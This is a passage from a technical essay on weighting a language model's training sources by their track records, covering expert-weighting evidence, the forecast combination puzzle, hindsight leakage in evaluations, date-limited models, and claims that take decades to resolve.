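However, two standard errors is a stricter test than a developer needs. With shrinkage, a short record changes the weight only slightly, so the developer can use it without first proving that one source is better than another. The correlation between measured and true accuracy across all the sources matters more. If each source's accuracy stays constant and the right starting record is worth s claims, this correlation is about √(n / (n + s)) after n claims. The table shows it for sources that average 60% accuracy. The middle column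 uses the starting record of 50 claims from the earlier example, which is right if true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The last column uses 200 claims, which is right if the standard deviation is about 3.5 points.

| Resolved claims per source | Correlation if sources differ by about 7 points | Correlation if sources differ by about 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
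| 50 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

In experiments by Zahn and colleagues, outside quality scores were useful at a correlation of 0.7 but barely useful at 0.5. If the same holds for language models, 180 claims would be enough in both columns, while 20 would be too few in either.

### Do accurate forecasters stay accurate?

The table assumes that a source's accuracy doesn't change. The best evidence on this comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for hundreds of events. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Across three pairs of consecutive seasons, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next averaged 0.70. That is high, but the accuracy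 score also depends on the share of questions a person answered, so part of the correlation may come from some people regularly answering a larger share than others.

The same records had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts, because any one outcome depends so much on luck. A source weight can therefore predict the overall accuracy of a newspaper's next few hundred claims well and still be a poor guide to whether one article is correct.

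Karvetski and colleagues also tested whether past accuracy improves a group's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty from the people with the best records. This clearly improved the mean forecast. The median was harder to improve, probably because extreme forecasts have little effect on it. Some of the benefit of using records therefore seems to come from removing a few very bad forecasts, which a developer could partly achieve without ranking the good ones.

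Other results suggest that skill persists. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the best and worst 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and found that the gap between them lasted over the years. If the ranking used scores from those same years, as seems likely, part of that gap results from how the groups were chosen. The superforecasters are stronger evidence. The organisers of the winning team in the geopolitical tournament put each year's top performers into elite teams, where they kept up their accuracy for the next two years, though working with other excellent forecasters may have helped them.

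When a source has a short record, its text may be a substitute. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to check forecasters' written explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of base rates or extreme confidence. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.55 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season and 0.16 with the accuracy of a single forecast, slightly better than the forecaster's record. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. A developer could use a score like this for new websites, although site owners who knew about it could tailor their writing to raise their scores.

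### Cooke's Classical Model

The longest test of weighting experts by their records comes from Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which governments and companies have used for questions such as the risks from melting ice sheets. An analyst asks each expert about quantities nobody can yet measure and about calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. For each quantity, the expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

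The analyst then computes two scores from the calibration questions. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that an expert whose ranges were correct would do at least as badly as this one did. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the 90% ranges, and the probability that seven or more do is roughly one in 110,000. The actual score also uses the middle estimates. The second score, information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights, and chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

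Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that used this method between 2006 and 2015. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, but this was a weak test because they scored it on the same questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier result of 44 wins in 45 studies for the same reason, and because it measured success with the method's own weighting formula.

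Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging the results over every such split. In a study with ten questions, eight set the weights and two tested them. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights scoring higher in at least 26 studies would be 0.001. The 80% split was one of the most favourable, though Colson and Cooke give reasons for choosing it. Across all split sizes, performance weights scored higher in 23 studies, and the corresponding probability is 0.018.

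At the 80% split, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones but about twice the information. Their combined score, the product of the two measures, was therefore about 1.5 times as high, and the gain came entirely from narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of statistical accuracy small, because experts often differ on that measure by a factor of thousands. But someone who cares mainly about statistical accuracy could prefer equal weights.

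The evidence for performance weights is better when the aim is a single best estimate. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of an older set of studies, in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions came from only 62 studies, so they are far from independent. In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used answers from 530 experts to compare ways of getting one number from a panel. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved the results by 46% over simply combining their middle estimates, and performance weights raised this to 65%, so most of the gain came from asking the experts how unsure they were.

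Earlier tests were less favourable. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, by leaving out one calibration question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of them, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the same kind of test to 40 studies and found no significant advantage for performance weights. They questioned whether the calibration questions were worth the effort. Both ways of combining experts beat relying on the single best one.

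Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses come up five heads and five tails. On the full record the experts deserve equal weights, and together they give tails 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's probabilities as under the second's. Weighted 4 to 1, the pair gives only 32% to tails, the result we removed and are about to test. The reverse happens when we remove a head. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than it really is.

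The objection to the earlier tests is fair, although it comes from the person who developed the method. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the Classical Model to 58 experts' forecasts of conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can help, but that no one can guarantee in advance that they will.

A developer couldn't copy these weights directly, because the Classical Model concentrates them on very few experts. That can work for a panel, but a language model has to learn from many sources. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted forecast scored exactly the same as the best expert, apparently because that expert got all the weight. In simulations with eight experts and 20 questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that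 the optimised weights were equivalent to using only 1.2 to 1.5 experts.

### The forecast combination puzzle

The main evidence for equal weights comes from economics and statistics, where researchers combine forecasts from several models. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of this research and finds wide agreement that simple averages are hard to beat. In M4, a recent international forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly data. Researchers call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on accuracy should do better when there is enough data to estimate them.

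The usual explanation is that there isn't enough data. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights, 54.5% and 45.5%, give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.545, less than 1% below the 0.550 that equal weights give. Weights estimated from past forecasts are also noisy. If the errors are normally distributed, estimated weights do better on average than equal weights only after about 120 past forecasts from each person. If the variances are 1 and 2, the best weights reduce the error variance more, from 0.75 to 0.67, and about eight past forecasts from each person are enough.

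Recent methods still have this problem. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to learn weights for combining two standard types of forecasting model. Those weights beat a plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the puzzle comes from how researchers estimate and test the weights. The usual tests are too weak to detect real improvements. In one simulation, the best weight was 0.25, far from equal. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test still detected the advantage of estimated weights less than half the time. A study that finds no significant difference between weighted and equal combinations may therefore have missed a real difference.

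Researchers normally fit each forecasting model separately and then estimate the weights. Frazier and colleagues also show that fitting the models and weights together, where feasible, removes the puzzle. This isn't feasible with newspapers, because the Courier's articles are already in print and nobody can refit them to complement the Herald's. Source weighting has to estimate the weights separately, which is less efficient, so the estimation problem remains even if Frazier and colleagues are right about its cause.

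Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give a reason to expect weights to do better on the web. In most published comparisons, somebody had already removed the poor forecasts, so the remaining ones deserved similar weights. Web text contains many sources that an economist would have left out. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can make a simple average much worse. In one of the paper's examples, one forecast uses the correct model and the other always predicts the long-run average. If the predictable part of the outcome has a variance of 4 and the random part a variance of 1, the correct model's error variance is close to 1, but an equal average of the two forecasts has an error variance of about 2.

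### From panels of experts to millions of websites

Records justify unequal weights when sources differ a lot, the differences last, and the records are long enough to measure them. Equal weighting assumes instead that differences in measured performance come from chance, not from the experts themselves. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls this the Random Expert Hypothesis. The tournament results make it hard to believe for individual forecasters. Whether it holds for newspapers is an open question, which a developer could answer with fairly little work by scoring a few hundred of them over two periods and comparing the results.

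Tournament forecasters and panel members also answer the same questions, which makes their scores comparable. Websites choose which claims to make, so comparing them fairly requires an informed outsider's forecast for each claim. Such forecasts also correct for sources that make only safe claims.

A tournament record also belongs to one person, while a newspaper's record mixes the work of many people, some of whom have left. Scoring reporters separately would be closer to what the tournaments measured, but each reporter has fewer claims than the paper, and many pages have no byline. A sensible compromise would be to shrink each reporter's record towards the paper's average instead of the average of all sources.

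A panel's weights apply directly to its forecast, but source weights apply to a model's training, and the model may only learn to imitate the more accurate sources. None of the research on panels tests whether weighting training sources makes a model itself more accurate.

The estimation problem carries over to the web and is worse there, because there are far more weights to estimate and most sources have few resolved claims. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that when we are uncertain how forecasters compare, a plausible default is to assume they perform equally well. This suggests giving sources without a usable record the average weight. In the study by Hemming and colleagues, nobody could have used credentials to pick out the experts who beat their group's average, so credentials can't replace the missing records.

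The evidence is strongest for reducing the weight of clearly bad sources. They are much less accurate than other sources, so records of a few dozen claims may be enough to identify them, and one poor source can reduce the accuracy of an average by more than fine distinctions among good sources can increase it. A developer could start with three weights, such as 0.5 for sources with clearly poor records, 1 for most sources, and 1.5 for the few with long and excellent records. Three weights are much easier to estimate than a separate weight for every site, and a source given the wrong weight still stays in the training data.

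## Can hindsight be kept out of the records and the tests?

Every source weight relies on hindsight because it depends on how old claims turned out. That is legitimate if the aim is to build the best model today. A developer who knows that the bridge opened in May 2024 can raise the Herald's weight, lower the Courier's, and train on everything both papers have printed. People who ask the model about a future bridge have no reason to object to the developer using that knowledge.

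Knowledge of outcomes also spoils a test of whether the weights help. Suppose the developer asks the finished model how likely the bridge was, in March 2021, to open before the end of 2022. A low answer may show good judgement, or only that the training text included reports of the delay. Hindsight also makes judgement harder to teach, because a model that remembers outcomes can lower its loss without learning to weigh evidence. Both problems are forms of hindsight leakage, in which information from after a claim's date enters the record, the training text or the test as if it had been available then.

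### How later information gets in

A judge who knows the outcome will tend to read a vague claim generously. Suppose the Herald wrote in 2021 that the bridge's contractor faced "difficult years", and the contractor went bankrupt in 2025. A judge who remembers the bankruptcy may count the claim as a correct forecast, although in 2021 "difficult years" could have meant only lower profits. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if its training data mentions the bankruptcy.

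Hindsight can also affect which claims enter the record. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, looked at test questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A scorer who starts from events and searches backwards for articles that predicted them has a similar problem, because the search will miss forecasts of things that never happened.

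Distant deadlines cause a subtler error. If the Courier says that a second bridge will open before 2030, a record compiled in 2026 can count that claim as right but never as wrong, because the bridge could still open by then. A newspaper that makes many such predictions gets credit without risk. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

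Hindsight can also enter through web pages that change after their stated date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100. A language model checked the pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

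One search about North Korean missile tests, with a cutoff in 2021, returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose page included a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

These leaks made a forecasting model look much better than it was. On 93 questions from 2025, its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or answers. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so the clean pages hardly helped. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs. Later information appeared on 46% of the Google pages for 2021 questions and 27% of those for 2025 questions. Track records depend on old claims, so they are especially exposed to leaks.

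Filters reduce leaks of hindsight but don't remove them all. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting models, 137 of 10,000 search results still stated later facts after filtering. At that rate (1.37%), a forecast that uses 20 results has a 24% chance of including at least one leak, if leaks are independent. A scorer can do better by using copies that a crawler saved at the time, since a page saved in 2021 can't contain an edit from 2023.

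Databases change too. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A scorer using one of these databases could mark a newspaper wrong for correctly reporting what Enron had announced.

Even unaltered archives contain some hindsight, because people keep what later turns out to matter. Suppose 1,000 bloggers each make five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. About 31 of them will get all five right. If readers preserve those blogs and the others disappear, someone compiling records ten years later will find 31 perfect forecasters and no sign that they were lucky.

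Search engines add to this effect. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high, although the institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may predate the cutoff, so checking their dates wouldn't reveal the bias.

A developer can also introduce hindsight by testing the weights on the same claims used to set them. Suppose every source has an underlying accuracy of 60% and 20 resolved claims. About one source in eight will have at least 15 right, and this group will average 78%. Weights that favour the group will look excellent on those 20 claims but won't improve accuracy on the next 20. For the same reason, performance weights in Cooke's Classical Model looked better on the questions used to set them than on held-out ones.

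Training on outcomes can teach a model what happened instead of how to predict it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains first on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries. It can answer the second question using the answer to the first, because the winner of the election must have won a primary. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has always trained on what happened just before each event, so it trains only on short-range forecasting.

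### Models that already know the outcome

*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gave an early demonstration that models use later knowledge even when told not to. Sarkar and Vafa looked for predictions that a model could get right only with such knowledge. In their first test, they gave Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the date of the call.

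The model mentioned COVID-19, a name that didn't exist yet, in 6.8% of its answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, the figure was 12.2%, so the instruction removed less than half of the most obvious leaks. Less obvious leaks are harder to count. The model mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0% of its answers about 2020, but in only 2.2% when it predicted risks for 2019 from calls made in 2018.

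The second test used 732 elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. The model received biographies of the two leading candidates and had to name the likelier winner, using only information from before election day. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, which political scientists consider practically unpredictable. Some of this success may have come from biographies that mentioned the office the candidate had won, because the researchers downloaded them after the elections.

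Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably help either. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. When they also removed product names, it identified 61%. A language model may therefore still recognise the Herald or the story after a scorer hides the newspaper's name.

Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembers the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the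 questions. A model's knowledge fits the world just after its cutoff better than the world a year later, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

A flat pattern doesn't prove that a test is clean either. Zhang and Stadie prove that no test using only forecasts and outcomes can separate leakage from ordinary up-to-date knowledge, however many questions it includes. The tester also needs something like a comparable model that can't know the answers, or a reliable cutoff date at which to look for a sudden drop in performance.

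A partial memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as pulling an honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If the honest probability is p, the outcome is y (1 or 0) and the strength of the pull is w, then

leaked forecast = (1 − w)p + wy

leaked Brier penalty = (1 − w)²(p − y)²

Suppose a forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome would have given the bridge a 60% chance of opening in time. It didn't, so the Brier penalty is 0.36. If a faint memory of the delay pulls the model's forecast halfway to zero, to 30%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

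To test their methods, they planted leaks. They trained two copies of one language model on 95 million tokens, which included news-style documents about forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

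This can mislead anyone testing source weights. Giving more weight to good newspapers may also expose the model to more reports of how events turned out. The weighted model would then score better on questions from before the cutoff, even if it had learned nothing about whom to trust. The advantage would probably be largest on surprising outcomes, where a developer most wants to see good judgement.

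Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among models in actual use. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. In the experiment with planted leaks, such a drop was about twice the true improvement per question, so 0.078 may be too high. They found no significant leakage in five other models that looked suspicious on the usual check, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Source weighting might improve a Brier score by less than that, so a test can pass such an audit and still contain enough leakage to hide or imitate the benefit.

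Published cutoff dates aren't fully reliable either. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October, but the researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after any stated cutoff.

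### Training models on old text

The most direct way to keep hindsight out is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, which is one form of timestamped pretraining. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans calls these vintage models in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Researchers could ask a model trained on text up to 2019 to forecast the course of the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence arrived, and score it immediately because they know what happened. Evans also suggests testing whether a model trained on text up to 1989 could reinvent the web.

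Evans accepts that some hindsight will still leak in, because what we store depends on what we care about now. Training is also expensive, so Evans proposes forked chronological training. The developer trains one model on text in date order up to 2021, then makes two copies. One copy gets more passes over the old text, and the other gets text from 2022 to 2024. Old text is also scarce, but a weak model trained only on old text could write variations on it for a stronger model to learn from. A modern model would write better variations, but they might contain modern knowledge.

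Several teams have since built such models. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained their first ChronoGPT model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on one later year's text at a time, saving a copy after each year up to 2024. They did the same with ChronoBERT, a model that fills in missing words. To look for leaks, they asked each ChronoBERT copy to name the president who took office after each of several elections. No copy correctly named a first-time president from after its cutoff.

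He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, then trained larger ChronoGPT models to follow instructions. Example instructions can also leak later knowledge, because people or modern models wrote them recently. The team had GPT-4.1 check the examples and kept only those it classified with high confidence as needing no knowledge from after 1999. The resulting models correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about major events before their cutoffs, such as the Enron scandal, and none of 76 about later ones. This rules out gross leakage, but the prompts covered only six events, and a model that fails to name an event may still have learned a little about it.

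The restriction on text made the models' answers worse. In a standard evaluation, the ChronoGPT models' answers beat those of a slightly larger Qwen model only 12.6% to 16.8% of the time. The Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as much text, which probably explains most of the gap.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a cleaner but more compute-intensive approach. They trained twelve models from scratch, with annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. A modern model wrote the instruction examples, which were questions and answers about documents from each year. It could use only words from the document and a fixed list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns. A program rejected any example that contained other words.

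The team checked the cutoffs by measuring how well the models predicted company news headlines from each quarter. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse for headlines after 2020, and the other models' predictions also worsened after their own cutoffs. The average score across seven tests rose only from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model, so an earlier cutoff alone did little harm. But on a broad test of academic knowledge, all the models scored about 25%, no better than guessing. A developer couldn't rely on models this weak to judge whether a claim about corrosion had come true.

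In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with a larger model, PIT-4B, which they trained on a trillion tokens in date order. The table compares the 2024 versions of the three families with Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model from Google. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | HellaSwag score |
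|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | about 70 billion tokens | 43.9% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens | 53.2% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 72.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | no date limit | 76.0% |

However, PIT-4B averaged 58.1 across seven tests, while Gemma averaged 69.2. Kelly and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the scale of training. That is plausible, because the 2024 version's training text was missing only a few recent years, so the date limit can't explain much of the difference.

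These models also let researchers measure how much hindsight improves a forecast. The teams used financial news to predict stock returns, and their results differ. Yan and colleagues had models classify 61,290 sets of headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. They compared models from the year before each headline with the 2024 model, which was trained on later text. The 2024 model's return relative to risk was 3.65, against 3.20 for the earlier models. The differences between its judgements and theirs also helped to predict returns. This is evidence of hindsight, though slightly better training text may have contributed.

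He and colleagues found little difference between their dated ChronoBERT models, at 4.80, and the much larger Llama 3.1, at 4.90. Kelly and colleagues also found that dated models came close to versions that had seen the full period. But daily stock returns are a weak test for source weighting, because few articles mention how a particular share moved the day after a particular headline. Hundreds would report that a bridge had opened, so a model could remember the opening much more easily.

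Models trained only on text from before a set date can still contain hindsight because of how that text was chosen. Yan and colleagues used educational pages selected by a modern classifier, whose choices may reflect what people value now. They also sorted pages by the date a crawler saved them. This keeps later information out, but a page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, so crawl dates are too imprecise for building a track record.

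### Would date labels be enough?

A cheaper option is to train one model on text from all periods and show it the date of every document. Evans calls this a compartmentalized model, because a user could ask it to answer as of a particular year. Evans warns that it wouldn't be a true vintage model, since later information could affect its answers about earlier years.

*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) reports a problem of this kind. Its model, TLM-1, learned from about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with each passage labelled by year. For the sentence "President ___ made a speech today", it gave Obama as the most likely name whatever the year on the label. This may be because TLM-1 started from an existing model that had learned without date labels. Training from scratch with labels might work better.

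They recovered the right presidents by putting each of four names into the sentence and asking the model which year the sentence came from. They gave the four names equal starting probabilities. Suppose the model gives 1995 a probability of 20% when the name is Clinton and 1% when it is any of the other three. Clinton's probability for 1995 is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 87%.

This correction finds the words that suit a year, but it doesn't remove information about later years from the model, so a date label can't keep hindsight out of a test. The label could still help a model for today's users distinguish forecasts from later reports.

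### A walk-forward test of source weights

A walk-forward test computes the weights from information available by a given date and evaluates them only on later claims. Financial researchers already work this way. Kelly and colleagues used their December 2013 model for news from 2014, their December 2014 model for news from 2015, and so on. A test of source weights with a cutoff at the end of 2023 could run as follows.

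| Period | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Up to 31 December 2023 | Scores claims with deadlines that have passed, using only pages saved by that date |
| 31 December 2023 | Freezes the weights and trains models only on text saved by that date |
| January to December 2024 | Collects new claims, with the date of each |
| End of 2025 | Resolves the claims with deadlines that have passed and scores the models |

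The developer can run all these steps today from saved pages. The Courier's claim that the bridge would open before the end of 2022 counts against it, because the deadline had passed by the cutoff. A 2023 claim in the Courier that the bridge would open by June 2024 would not affect its weight, even though we now know the claim was right. Reports of the opening in May 2024 stay out of the training text. A newspaper's claim in February 2024 that the bridge would open by the summer would belong in the test.

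A modern language model used as the judge may have been trained on reports of the contractor's 2025 bankruptcy, even when it is scoring claims as of 2023, and vintage models are too weak to replace it. The developer could require the judge to cite, for every decision, a passage from a page saved by the cutoff, and have people check a sample. The judge could still favour passages that fit later events, but people could see the evidence it cited.

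At least three models of the same size are necessary. The first is trained with equal weights for all sources, and the second with the track-record weights. The third is trained with the track-record weights shuffled among sources of similar size and type. If the second model beats the first but not the third, the benefit came from something other than the track records, such as showing the model more news.

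The developer should remove the newspaper's name from each claim, because the aim is to find out what the models believe about the world. If the test gives them background articles, all three should get the same ones, from pages saved before the claim's date. Small models may be too weak to state sensible probabilities. The developer could instead measure how much probability each one gives to a sentence stating the true outcome and to a matching sentence stating a false one.

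Hindsight can also enter when the developer decides how strongly the weights should favour accurate sources. If the developer tried ten strengths on the 2024 claims and reported the best one, the test would become part of the training. The developer can instead choose the strength in an earlier round, using weights and text from before the end of 2021 and testing on claims from 2022 that were settled by the end of 2023. That strength then stays fixed for the 2024 test.

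The number of test claims needed to detect a benefit depends on its size. Suppose weighting improves the Brier score by 0.01, and the difference between two models' scores on one claim has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error over n claims is 0.1/√n, so the benefit equals two standard errors when n is 400. A benefit of 0.005 would need 1,600 claims. Both numbers would be higher if the claims were related. For example, a newspaper that had always favoured the winning party in the 2024 US presidential election could appear accurate on hundreds of political forecasts because of that one result. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating such tests over separate periods with different starting dates.

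Training three models at each of three cutoffs would require nine runs. Each DatedGPT run took about 2,000 hours on one graphics processor, so nine runs at that scale would take about 18,000 hours, compared with about 24,000 for the twelve DatedGPT models. A university team could therefore do the computing. Collecting and scoring the claims would probably be harder.

Even then, the people who design the test know what happened in 2024, and this may influence which topics or sources they choose. The only complete protection is to make the choices before the events. A developer could freeze the weights and the models at the end of 2026, record the models' answers to claims made in 2027, and wait for the outcomes. Claims with short deadlines would give results within months, but it would take much longer to learn whether the weights help with slower questions such as corrosion.

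## What can be done about claims that take decades to resolve?

Claims about elections, football matches and share prices resolve within weeks or months, while claims about climate, nutrition, institutions or basic science can stay open for decades. A track record compiled today therefore mostly measures how accurate a source is on questions that resolve quickly. A developer who turns that record into a single weight will also apply it to the source's articles on subjects where claims resolve slowly.

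Forecasting research has the same gap. Open Philanthropy notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, which won the US geopolitical forecasting tournament, had horizons of one to six months. It adds that forecasters of sport or weather may get better Brier scores than forecasters of rare disasters simply because their subjects are easier to predict.

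### How a fast record misleads

In this invented example, the Daily mostly covers politics and sport, and the Quarterly mostly covers science and institutions. Each has made 500 claims.

| | The Daily | The Quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast claims, all resolved | 320 right of 400 (80%) | 70 right of 100 (70%) |
| Slow claims resolved so far | 5 right of 10 (50%) | 30 right of 40 (75%) |
| Record today | 325 of 410 (79%) | 100 of 140 (71%) |
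| All slow claims, decades from now | 50 right of 100 (50%) | 300 right of 400 (75%) |
| Final record | 370 of 500 (74%) | 370 of 500 (74%) |

With the same shrinkage and log-odds formula as before, today's records give the Daily about 1.6 times the Quarterly's weight, even though their final records will be equal and the Daily does no better than chance on slow subjects. Scoring slow claims separately puts the Quarterly ahead, but the estimates after shrinkage are only 67% for the Quarterly and 58% for the Daily, because few slow claims have resolved.

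Recent sources are also hard to score because the claims that resolve early can be unrepresentative. Suppose two websites started in 2021 and made forecasts about the same 100 technologies. The first said that all of them would be in use by 2041, and the second said that none would. If 40 arrive at an even rate over the twenty years, ten will be in use by 2026. At that point, the first site will have been right about all ten and the second about none. By 2041, the first will have been right about 40% of the technologies and the second about 60%.

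The remedy is again to count only claims whose deadlines have passed. But then neither site would have a record on slow claims until 2041, while a newspaper founded in 1950 could already have a long one.

### Scoring predictions from decades ago

Old predictions are the only direct evidence on long-range accuracy. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on a study of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research firm Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology and its effects, and graded each one. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

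| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Asimov's predictions were for 36 years ahead on average, and Clarke's for about 37. Most predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each of these the average horizon of its author's dated predictions. Some of the predictions judged wrong may therefore only be early.

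Heinlein's overall accuracy was lower than Asimov's, but only by about 1.4 standard errors, even if we treat every prediction as independent. Many weren't independent. For example, Arb split one sentence by Clarke about the robots of 2019 into at least five predictions and marked four of them right. The predictions also varied in difficulty. Of those Arb rated as hard, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17, which is better evidence of a difference than the overall figures.

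An accuracy score can depend more on who grades the claims than on who made them. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cited a list of his predictions as 86% accurate, but when the technology writer Dan Luu checked the same list, he put the figure at 7%.

Another evaluator applied Arb's grading scale to the 2021 essay on the future of AI. The scale gives 2 points for a right prediction, 1 for an ambiguous one and 0 for a wrong one. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* reports an average of 1.43 for the essay and 0.82 for Asimov, although its yearly counts work out to 1.34 for the essay. One person did the grading in about an hour. The essay's predictions also covered only the next one to three years, and the share that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. A weight based on this comparison would reward the essay largely for its shorter horizon.

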